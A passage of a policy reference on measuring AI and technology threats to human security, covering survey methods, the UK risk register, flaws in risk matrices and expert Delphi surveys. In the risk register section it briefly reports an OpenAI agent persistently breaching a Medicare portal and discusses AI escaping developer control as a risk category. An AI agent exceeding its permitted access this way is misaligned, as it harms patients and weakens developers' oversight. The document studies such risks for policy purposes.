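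Suppose employers in one region introduce AI widely, and over five years the share of people below a threshold rises from 20% to 26%. In a similar region where few employers use AI, it rises from 20% to 23%. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two increases, 3 percentage points, or about two fewer secure years for someone with a life expectancy of 70. This estimate is reliable only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the share changed similarly in both regions over the several years before AI was introduced.

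Places that adopt a technology often differ from those that don't, which makes it hard to isolate the technology's effects by comparing them. Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, so a careless researcher could conclude that the cameras caused unrest that came before them. A government that plans to introduce AI in its benefits offices could avoid this problem by choosing at random which offices receive it first, then comparing them with the offices still waiting.

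When a technology reaches everyone at once, researchers have no unexposed group to study. They can still compare people who are more and less exposed to it, as the payroll study of young American workers did across occupations. But this method detects only differences between groups, so it would show no effect if forged videos reduced everyone's trust by the same amount.

UNDP's latest data come from surveys between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT's release, and the World Values Survey planned its next wave for 2024 to 2026. Comparing the two will show whether people feel less secure than they did before generative AI became common, but not whether AI is responsible, because the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine happened in between.

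Slow effects are also hard to separate from chance. If a country surveys 1,000 randomly chosen people each year, and the true share below a threshold starts at 20% and rises by half a percentage point a year, the rise will take about seven years to exceed the margin of error. With 10,000 people, it would take a little over two years. A few years without a detectable decline are therefore weak evidence that there is no decline.

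Some harms appear only after a long delay. If junior doctors never learn to work without AI, the harm may not show until their senior colleagues retire. Researchers should decide in advance how long a delay they expect, because otherwise they can keep trying different delays until one fits the data. Someone who tests 20 indicators at five different delays makes 100 comparisons, and about five will look statistically significant at the 5% level by chance, even if the technology has no effect.

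### A small set of indicators

A separate indicator for each way these technologies could cause harm would be more useful than another combined index, because a rise in one indicator could not hide a fall in another. Some of the data for these indicators already exist.

| Route of damage | Indicator | Regular data now |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Share of young workers in jobs that use their training | Yes in many rich countries, less often in poorer ones |
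| Relationships | Time spent with other people, compared by hours of chatbot use | Partly, since time-use surveys rarely cover chatbots |
| Skills | Errors by staff on days when they work without AI | No, only occasional studies |
| Public information | Share of people who say most others can be trusted | Yes, but often with years between surveys |
| Political freedom | Share of people who avoid criticising officials because someone may be watching | Partly, since surveys such as Afrobarometer ask how free people feel to speak |
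| Biology | Share of DNA orders that suppliers screen for dangerous sequences | No regular public count |
| Computer networks | Treatments that patients miss because of computer failures | Partly, after large incidents |
| Neurotechnology | Share of workers whose employers monitor their brain activity | No |

The indicators for biology and neurotechnology measure exposure rather than harm. Engineered outbreaks are so rare that counting them would be almost no help in judging whether the risk was rising. Checking whether suppliers screen their orders gives earlier information, although good screening doesn't guarantee safety.

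For the other routes, measures of the harm itself matter more, but changes in them are harder to trace to a cause. Trust in other people, for example, depends on crime, inequality and politics as well as forged media. Testing whether people can recognize genuine recordings would tell researchers much more about the effect of deepfakes than asking about trust, but much less about social cohesion. A country that can afford both measures should collect them and publish separate results by sex, age group and region, since a national average can stay level while one group's situation gets much worse.

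According to UNDP's *Towards peace with nature*, the 2026 *Human Development Report* will introduce new approaches to measuring human development, and its early findings emphasise trust and the quality of people's relationships. But governments and employers can collect baselines without waiting for a new international index. A hospital that plans to buy an AI system next year can record now how well its doctors work without one. Once all its doctors have used the system for several years, the hospital can no longer collect that baseline.

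## How a risk matrix sorts and ranks threats

A government that knows how each kind of harm is changing still has to decide which to deal with first. To do this, many governments and companies use a risk matrix, a grid that places each risk by its likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and its matrix is a useful example of how officials build one.

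### Building the grid

The first step is to choose categories, which prompt officials to look for risks they might otherwise forget. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) had nine categories, including terrorism, cyber attacks, accidents, natural hazards and disease. The current edition contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

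The responsible department writes a scenario for each risk, because "pandemic" could mean anything from mild influenza to plague. Britain uses a "reasonable worst case", which is the worst plausible version of the risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. In the current pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. The score applies only to that scenario, so a badly chosen scenario can mislead planners even if they score it carefully. Before COVID-19, the British pandemic scenario assumed influenza. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) says that the approach now includes all five routes by which disease can spread.

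Officials also need a time horizon, the period over which they assess a risk's likelihood and harm. The register uses two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, which can change quickly, and five years for everything else. Suppose a serious cyber attack and a serious flood each have a 6% chance of happening in any year. The attack has about a 12% chance of happening at least once in two years, while the flood has about a 27% chance in five. The flood therefore gets a higher likelihood score, even though both are equally likely in any one year.

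Officials then estimate the likelihood and impact of each scenario and convert both into scores from 1 to 5. To estimate the likelihood of an attack, they consider the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. To estimate impact, they score harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, the environment and international relations, then combine the seven scores. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the scores. The impact figures below are examples from the 2025 edition.

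| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Anyone who relies on these bands values a life more highly in a large disaster than in a small one, though perhaps nobody intended this. The reason is that from one score to the next, deaths rise about fivefold but costs rise tenfold. At the top of the lowest band, eight deaths count the same as almost £10 million, or a little over £1 million each. At the top of the fourth band, 1,000 deaths count the same as almost £10 billion, or almost £10 million each.

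The last step is to colour the cells. JPT's *Risk management*, an oil-industry article, describes the usual scheme, in which green means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible" and red means unacceptable. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers one English county, has four levels, from low to critical. JPT reports that most of the papers it examined coloured their cells inconsistently, so that some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones.

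On the 2026 national matrix, a pandemic has a catastrophic impact and a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. Two new entries, disruption to national data infrastructure and "digital resilience failure", have the same likelihood and an impact one step lower. Officials based the digital resilience entry partly on the global IT outage of July 2024.

Scores can change greatly between editions. Failure of the water supply went from the lowest impact score in 2025 to the highest in 2026, because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services. The water system can't have changed that much in a year, so the 2025 score must have been very uncertain. The 2025 edition shows uncertainty as lines on each risk's own page, but not on the main matrix.

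### Slow risks and the place of AI

The British government treats AI as a chronic risk, so it appears in the register mainly as something that makes other risks worse. For example, the 2026 guide warns that AI can automate and speed up cyber attacks and help less skilled people carry them out.

The register covers only acute risks. It included chronic risks until 2020, but the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) says officials dropped them from the classified assessment in 2022 and then from the public version. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* says the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended the separation. In July 2025 the UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate assessment of 26 chronic risks.

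A flood of a given size either happens within five years or doesn't, so officials can estimate its probability. Pollution, antibiotic resistance and AI are already having effects, but it is uncertain how far those effects will go. The government concluded that ordinary estimates of likelihood and impact are less effective for these ongoing risks. The two kinds of risk also need different responses, such as rescue teams within hours for a flood and years of changes to education and employment policy for a shortage of trained workers.

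For each chronic risk, analysts reviewed the evidence, used scenarios and workshops to explore possible futures, and mapped the risk's connections to other risks. They described the current situation, what might happen soon and what remains uncertain in the longer term, but did not score the risk.

The chapter on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and job losses, as well as gains in productivity and medicine. It suggests that AI-enabled disinformation could soon increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people affected by job losses. Pauwels described a similar sequence, from insecure work to weaker trust. Neither Pauwels nor the government quantifies it. The chapter also suggests that AI could help some workers by reducing the skill that certain jobs require, making them easier to enter.

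The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament. That may be often enough to track the risks of an ageing population, but it may be too slow for AI, which has changed considerably since July 2025.

An AI system that escapes its developers' control is also hard to classify as acute or chronic. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk, and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal, less than four months later, happened at a specific time and needed a quick response, so it was an acute event, even though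 the growing capability behind it is a chronic risk. British departments must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in the acute events they assess, which should help them identify cases like this one.

### Sorting by cause, by domain or by who is harmed

The choice of categories affects the scores as well as the layout. Suppose officials give "misuse of AI" a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which scores 4 for likelihood in the British system. If they split that entry into five kinds of misuse with a 2% chance each, every new entry scores 3. The total danger is about the same, but it now looks less urgent.

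Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023), in *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control*, sorted AI risks by cause. They distinguished four classes:

- misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm;
- accidents, in which a system fails in a way nobody wanted;
- agential risks, in which a capable system pursues harmful goals of its own;
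- structural risks, in which AI changes incentives or the balance of power, even if every system works as its owner intended.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that people who consider only misuse and accidents will miss structural risks. Most of the slow damage to work and political influence is structural, so a list limited to misuse and accidents would omit it.

Sorting by cause helps people choose a remedy. Checking who buys a powerful model may reduce misuse, but it won't lead an insurance company to hire more junior clerks. But one event can have several causes. The Medicare breach looks like an accident, but the agent's persistence could be an early sign of agential risk, and the lack of a law requiring prompt disclosure is a structural problem. An official who must choose one category will tend to overlook remedies for the others.

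*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines risks from dozens of earlier lists. It classifies each risk by whether the source attributes it to a person or an AI system, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. It also sorts the risks into seven domains, including misinformation, privacy and security, and human-computer interaction. The domains originally had 23 subdomains, and a later update added a 24th for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

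The MIT scheme is especially good for finding gaps in a list of risks. A company could compare its own list with the 24 subdomains and notice, for example, that it had forgotten "loss of human agency and autonomy". However, the number of entries in a subdomain shows how often people have written about a risk, not how likely it is, so a fashionable danger can have more entries than a common one.

Pauwels's 2019 report instead looks at the technologies that combine with AI, such as biotechnology and affective computing. This makes it easier to see which specialists need to work together. But an employer can use AI to replace workers without combining it with another technology, so a list of combinations would leave that threat out.

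To assess human security, officials must ask who is harmed and what they lose. UNDP's seven components of human security categorize these harms, though a threat that does several kinds of harm will appear under several components. The table describes the main ways each threat could damage each component.

**Technological threats and the seven components of human security (this reference's own synthesis)**

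| Threat | Economic | Food | Health | Environmental | Personal | Community | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of work | Fewer jobs | Less money for food | Worse mental health | – | – | Loss of colleagues | Less bargaining power |
| Sycophantic and companion chatbots | – | – | Stronger delusions | – | – | Less time with other people | – |
| Loss of professional skills | Fewer trained beginners | – | Missed diagnoses | – | – | – | Officials unable to check decisions |
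| Forged media and AI persuasion | Fraud | – | Bad medical advice | – | Incitement to violence | Distrust between groups | Misled voters |
| Surveillance and automated administration | Benefits wrongly stopped | Less money for food | – | – | Police abuse | Fear of meeting others | Suppressed protest |
| AI with biology | Closed workplaces | Crop or livestock disease | Engineered outbreak | Damage to wildlife | Deliberate attack | Isolation | Lasting emergency powers |
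| AI with computer networks | Frozen payments | Interrupted deliveries | Delayed treatment | Industrial pollution | Extortion | Distrust of shared services | Disrupted elections |
| AI with neurotechnology | Unfair loss of pay | – | Abandoned implants | – | Coercion | – | Loss of mental privacy |

An entry in the matrix means only that the harm could happen, and the evidence varies widely between entries. Cyber attacks have already delayed treatment, and a bankrupt company has abandoned patients with implants, but nobody has yet used an AI-assisted outbreak to justify lasting emergency powers.

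Only threats from biology and computer networks could affect all seven components. These are mainly acute risks, which a matrix handles fairly well. Most of the other threats affect fewer components but could reach people every day for years. The environmental column is nearly empty partly because the table omits the effects of running AI systems, such as the rising energy consumption that the Chronic Risks Analysis mentions.

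A health minister who reads down the health column will find chatbots, unemployment, lost skills and forged medical advice alongside outbreaks and cyber attacks. Other departments are responsible for several of these risks, and if each department ranks only its own, they may all miss the total effect on health.

### How a matrix can misrank risks

A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even if all the estimates are correct. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) demonstrates this mathematically by comparing matrix rankings with expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by impact.

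Suppose likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1, and each axis has five equal bands. A risk with a likelihood of 0.39 and an impact of 0.39 falls in the second band on both axes, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. Another risk, with a likelihood of 0.01 and an impact of 0.81, falls in the first and fifth bands, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5 and ranks higher. But the first risk's expected loss (likelihood times impact) is about 0.152, roughly 19 times the second's 0.0081. An official might still reasonably prioritize the rarer, more severe risk because its worst outcome is so bad, but should do so deliberately, not because of how the bands round the numbers.

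Better colouring can't fully solve the problem. One of Cox's minimum requirements was that every risk in a red cell should have a greater expected loss than every risk in a green one. Suppose a green cell and the red cell to its right share a border at a likelihood of 0.4, and both cover impacts from 0.6 to 0.8. A risk in the red cell with a likelihood of 0.41 and an impact of 0.61 has an expected loss of 0.25, while a risk in the green cell with a likelihood of 0.39 and an impact of 0.79 has a greater expected loss of 0.31.

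The green risk is larger than the red one, which breaks the rule. This happens wherever a red cell shares a side with a green one, because expected loss rises along that side. A consistent matrix therefore needs yellow cells between red and green. But the same reasoning applies to the border between yellow and red, so some yellow risks will be larger than some red ones.

A matrix also hides differences within a cell. In the bottom-left cell of this grid, one risk might have an expected loss of 0.0001 (0.01 × 0.01) and another 0.0361 (0.19 × 0.19), 361 times as large. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that grouping risks this way can conceal important information when one risk is many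 times larger than the rest.

The errors are worst when likely risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, describes this pattern as quite common. Suppose a simpler grid has only "low" and "high" on each axis, divided at 0.5. Suppose also that every risk's likelihood and impact add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 is low on both axes, so it ranks below one with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1. Yet its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice the other's 0.065. The grid wrongly ranks every risk that is low on both axes below every risk that is high on one. A coin toss would get about half of these comparisons right, which is why Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless".

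The more frequent threats from AI may also be the less severe ones. Chatbots give slightly bad advice every day, whereas an engineered pandemic would be rare and devastating. A risk matrix is least reliable for comparing frequent, minor harms with rare, severe ones, which is the comparison people most want to make.

### Connections, slow damage and uneven harm

Cox's examples assume that officials can describe each risk with two numbers and consider it separately, but real risks are often connected. Suppose a national power cut and a failure of the phone network each have a 5% chance of happening within five years. The chance of both happening is 0.25% if they are independent, but 5% if every power cut also disables the phones. The matrix would look the same in both cases because it plots each risk separately.

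The British government now pays more attention to such connections. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* criticised the 2023 register for using "cascading" only twice to describe linked failures. The 2026 guide describes how a national power cut could start a rapid "domino effect" in water, communications and transport. It also draws on the power cuts that spread across Spain and Portugal in 2025. Scoring combined scenarios helps, but officials can write only a few of the possible combinations.

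Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that choosing protective measures from the top of a priority list can fail to give the most benefit when the measures' effects are correlated. Suppose a hospital can afford two of three measures. One backup generator would prevent 60 missed treatments a year during power cuts, and another would prevent 50 during the same cuts. Staff training would prevent 30 in other emergencies. A manager working down the list would buy both generators and prevent only about 60 missed treatments, while the first generator and the training would prevent 90.

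Chronic risks are difficult to place on a matrix because they have no single event to score. If doctors gradually lose the ability to work without AI, the likelihood of some loss may be close to 100%, while the impact depends on how much they lose and when the AI fails. Britain avoids this difficulty by assessing chronic risks separately, but this leaves it with no common scale for comparing them with floods or terrorist attacks. A minister with £100 million can't use the two assessments to choose between flood defences and training junior doctors to work without AI. Chronic risks could easily lose out on funding, since a flood has a score and its damage is easier to picture.

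One solution is to turn the slow change into an event with a threshold and a date. Officials could estimate how likely it is that, by 2036, doctors working without AI will miss at least a fifth more growths than they do now. Later measurements can show whether this happened. The estimate depends heavily on the threshold and date, so officials should publish estimates for several of each.

Averages can hide the worst outcomes and the people who suffer them. To protect sensitive information, the British government groups some risks, such as cyber attacks on infrastructure, and plots their average score. Suppose one attack scenario would kill four people and score 1, and another would kill 2,000 and score 5. Their average score would be 3, which corresponds to 41–200 deaths, although the average number of deaths would be 1,002.

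A single national score also shows little about who is affected. If a software fault delayed benefits for 50,000 disabled people for six weeks, the cost to the economy might be only tens of millions of pounds, an economic score of 2, but some of those people could go without food or heating. British officials collect information about vulnerable groups for each scenario, but the main matrix doesn't show it, so readers may take a limited average impact to mean limited harm for everyone.

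### The case for keeping the matrix

Despite these faults, matrices remain popular. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticizes them but acknowledges that they seem simple and intuitive, and that people praise them when little or no data is available. Talbot (2018) argues that they can present complex information concisely and help a workshop reach timely results. He also warns that they can produce misleading ratings when their users are inexperienced or biased, or have an agenda.

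Participants in a good workshop may learn more from their disagreements than from the final ranking. Suppose one expert gives a cyber attack on a hospital an impact of 2 and another gives it a 5. When they explain their scores, they discover that the first assumed the hospital could return to paper within a day and the second assumed it could not. The group now knows that it should test the paper system. Without a grid to fill in, both experts might have called the risk "serious" and never discovered that they disagreed.

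Because the British government publishes the matrix, outsiders can ask why the impact score for water failure rose from 1 to 5. The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disrupted services or mass casualties, so a mistaken ranking does less damage than it would if each risk had its own budget.

This argument supports using matrices to start a discussion, but gives little support for using their colours to divide money. Cox argued that the categories can't be used to allocate resources effectively. A workshop can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, and Cox noted in 2008 that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

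### Repairs

The simplest improvement is to keep the numerical estimates instead of replacing them with coloured cells. Suppose officials estimate that one threat has a 2–10% chance of happening and would kill 100–500 people, while another has a 0.5–2% chance and would kill 1,000–10,000. The expected number of deaths is between 2 and 50 for the first threat and between 5 and 200 for the second. These ranges overlap so much that officials can't say which threat is larger. If they see the ranges, they will know to find out more before deciding, rather than rely on a ranking based on two colours.

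Logarithmic bands, each covering values several times larger than the last, also improve a matrix. Five equal bands would put every risk with a likelihood below 20%, including most national disasters, in the same column. The British bands increase by a factor of about five, so they separate a 0.1% chance from a 10% chance.

Anyone combining scores from such bands should add them, not multiply them, because each extra point means the underlying risk is multiplied. Suppose one threat has a 0.1% chance of killing 3,000 people, and another has a 0.5% chance of killing 100. Their expected deaths are 3 and 0.5. In the British bands, the first threat scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, and the second scores 2 and 3. Multiplying the scores gives 5 and 6, which wrongly ranks the second threat higher, while adding them gives 6 and 5, the same order as the expected deaths.

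Adding scores doesn't remove the problem of wide cells. If a scenario has a 5–25% chance of killing 201–1,000 people, the expected number of deaths could be from 10 to 250. Logarithmic bands therefore work best for separating risks that differ enormously, and officials still need the original numbers to compare risks of similar size.

When nobody can give a credible probability, planners can use a set of scenarios instead. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, based on its review of the British method, recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty. A recent example is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its five scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to rapid progress that brings strong economic growth, widespread job losses and severe risks, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out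 five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

Officials can test a policy against all five scenarios and prefer one that works tolerably in each. Generous unemployment insurance, for example, would be valuable if many people lost their jobs and would cost relatively little if few did. A plan to train 100,000 people for one occupation might succeed only if AI progressed slowly. Scenarios don't show which future is most likely, so they are better for finding policies that would work in several futures than for ranking threats.

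The Chronic Risks Analysis includes an exercise for organisations to write their own scenarios. Participants choose several chronic risks, imagine how they might interact, and trace the consequences over 2–3, 3–5 and 5–20 years. In one example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, and firms try to hire more cyber security staff but can't find enough skilled people. A risk matrix would list AI, cyber attacks and the skills shortage as separate problems.

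A causal map goes further by drawing these connections as arrows from one risk to another. The government's analysts drew one for all their chronic risks and marked whether each effect reinforces or diminishes the next risk. They found that the dominance of a few global technology companies directly affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. Governments are therefore unlikely to reduce it much by tackling other problems and would need measures aimed at the companies themselves. Harm to vulnerable people is often the last step in a chain, so the analysts recommend acting on its causes as well as helping those affected.

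The number of arrows doesn't show how strong they are. One arrow from job losses to hunger could matter more than ten minor effects on company profits. The map also reflects what its makers believe, since they can draw only the connections they have thought of. With reliable estimates of each effect's strength, they could calculate which one to weaken first. Nobody has measured that strength for most of AI's long-term effects, so for now the estimates would have to come largely from experts' judgment.

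## What expert surveys find

Expert elicitation is a structured method for collecting and combining experts' judgments when data are scarce. Researchers use it to estimate the likelihood and harm of events that have rarely or never happened. They define each risk, a scale of harm and a deadline, then ask experts how likely each level of harm is by then.

Suppose an expert assigns probabilities to five levels of harm from forged media: 5% to negligible, 15% to minor, 40% to substantial, 30% to severe and 10% to catastrophic. Scoring the levels from 1 to 5 gives an expected severity of 3.25. The researchers average expected severity and the probability of catastrophe across the panel, then rank the risks by these averages.

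The choice of average can change the result. If four experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 3%, 5% and 50%, the mean is 15%, although three of the four think it is 5% or less. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 4%. A list of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would include this one if researchers used the mean, but not if they used the median.

Many panels use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds they see the others' ratings and reasons and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and an expert who misread a question can correct her answer. But a panel can converge on a mistake that all its members share.

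### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 AI risks, the categories in MIT's risk database. Their 272 experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

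For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
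| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

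| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

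The order within this group means little, because the average severities differ by only 0.05 points. Some of the risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, reports that experts estimated 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigation, only five did: dangerous capabilities, weapons, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance.

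Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of mitigation short, so each expert had to imagine the details. One may have pictured voluntary safety tests and another a strict licensing law. The lower figures suggest that experts think people can reduce these risks, but don't show which policies would work.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

On this scale, a catastrophe can mean more than a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. At an illustrative value of $10 million per life, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion would equal 10,000 deaths, which rank as severe rather than catastrophic.

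The two measures roughly agree at lower levels but diverge as the numbers grow. One death, valued at $10 million, is substantial by either measure. A disaster that killed 500,000 people would count as severe by its death toll, but those deaths would be valued at $5 trillion, 50 times the threshold for a financial catastrophe.

Losses of $100 billion have also happened before. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed more than a thousand people, but few people would consider it as bad as the loss of a million lives.

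The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion after a trial run because some risks already cost more than that each year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion has no level of its own. The researchers acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The 12.8% figure for false information therefore can't be read as the chance of a million deaths, since one expert may have pictured a stock market panic and another the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues argue that many systems for managing risk, such as American guidelines for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument is strong if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but weaker if it is a loss of $100 billion spread across the world, about a thousandth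 of a year's economic output. Asking about deaths, money and political rights separately would show which of these the experts fear.

### Slower harms on the same scale

This scale suits sudden harms better than slow ones. Its ten categories do not include mental health, loneliness, lost skills or lost work, so experts could count such harms only through their effects on something else, such as deaths, money or rights. The researchers acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the thresholds than a gradual social change doing so.

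"Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most. The severity scale may not have covered everything that worried them. However, only experts with relevant expertise rated its severity, while all of them could name it as a concern, so some may have been reacting to a prominent risk outside their field.

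"Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people handing key decisions to AI and losing the ability to shape their own lives. It was not among the five most severe risks. Experts estimated that, with mitigation, this risk and overreliance each had a 5–10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Delayed harms, such as doctors losing the skill to work without AI, would mostly appear after 2030, so the estimate largely leaves them out.

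Even with mitigation, experts still put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11%. They commented that automation could take some people's jobs while enriching the owners of AI systems, which technical safeguards cannot prevent. The financial threshold makes the 11% estimate hard to interpret. If two million people worldwide lost jobs paying $50,000 a year, they would lose $100 billion in wages in a year. Anyone counting lost wages this way might have given a much higher estimate, so some experts were probably imagining something worse.

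Experts disagreed about which risks mattered most. About 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, and 24% chose concentration of power. Even the most popular choice was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been if everyone had picked three risks at random (12.5%).

### Who would suffer and who should act

The experts also rated seven groups on vulnerability and responsibility, using a scale from 1 to 5. AI users and other people affected by AI had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. But people affected by AI scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with medians of 4 or 5. They considered suppliers of computing power and data the least vulnerable group.

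A woman whose bank uses AI to refuse her a loan can't inspect or repair the system. She depends on its developer, who loses little if the system treats her unfairly. Saeri and colleagues point out that airline passengers and patients are in a similar position, but compulsory standards and legal liability give manufacturers reasons to protect them. Comparable rules for AI are new or missing, and a developer that spends more on safety may fall behind its competitors.

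Some panellists disagreed. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that manufacturers would make blunt knives if the law held them more responsible than the people who misuse them. Better evidence could settle some disagreements about who is vulnerable. But responsibility is partly a moral question, so the panel's median summarises opinion, and events could not prove it right or wrong.

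The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable industries. Health care also scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Agriculture, manufacturing and hospitality scored lower because they use less AI, although job losses could still affect them.

### The Hamburg forecasts of 2021

An older survey offers an early chance to compare experts' forecasts with events. Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, a study from Hamburg, asked 30 experts in autumn 2021 about 12 military technologies. The experts, all based in Western Europe or North America, estimated how ready each technology would be in the United States, Russia and China by 2030 and 2040. They also judged its likely effects on three measures:

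- arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build more or better nuclear weapons;
- crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first;
- humanitarian principles, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

The last of these represents human security, but much more narrowly than UNDP does, since it leaves out jobs, health care and political freedom in peacetime.

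The experts scored how much each technology could strengthen or weaken each measure. On balance, they expected all 12 technologies to weaken at least one measure and six to weaken all three: AI for weapons, AI for cyber operations, AI for information warfare, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons and directed energy weapons such as lasers.

The experts were more hopeful about AI for intelligence and command, because clearer information might stop a crisis from escalating by mistake, but they still expected it to weaken humanitarian principles. Synthetic biology had by far the worst humanitarian score, since an infectious weapon would infect soldiers and civilians alike. Favaro and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 may have influenced that score by making outbreaks easy to imagine.

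The experts expected half of the technologies to be ready for military use by 2030 and nearly all by 2040. Their forecasts about AI look accurate so far. In March 2022 someone released a forged video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Drones in the war in Ukraine have since used software to follow targets after losing contact with their operators. NATO bought an AI system for intelligence and command in 2025. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its AI to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

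This was a fairly easy test, because the experts already considered AI for cyber operations and information warfare highly deployable in 2021. Their forecasts of harm are much harder to judge. Ukrainians quickly rejected the forged video. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers had approved human targets marked by an AI system, sometimes after about 20 seconds. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is correct, it supports the prediction that AI for intelligence would weaken protection for civilians.

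The forecasts about nuclear stability remain largely untested, because nobody can find out whether governments would have built fewer weapons since 2021 without AI.

### AI among the world's other risks

The Delphi and Hamburg panels compared technologies only with one another, so their results can't show how AI ranks against war or climate change. For the United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2024), 1,111 people rated 28 global risks between February and May 2024. They included officials from 83 governments, as well as people from business, academia, civil society and the UN.

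"Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" ranked 17th in importance, which combines a risk's likelihood by 2050 with its severity. Failure to act on climate change ranked first. But the scores were close, with AI at 31.0, 1.6 points below large-scale war in tenth place. AI was among the top ten in two of the seven regions: eastern and south-eastern Asia, and north Africa and western Asia.

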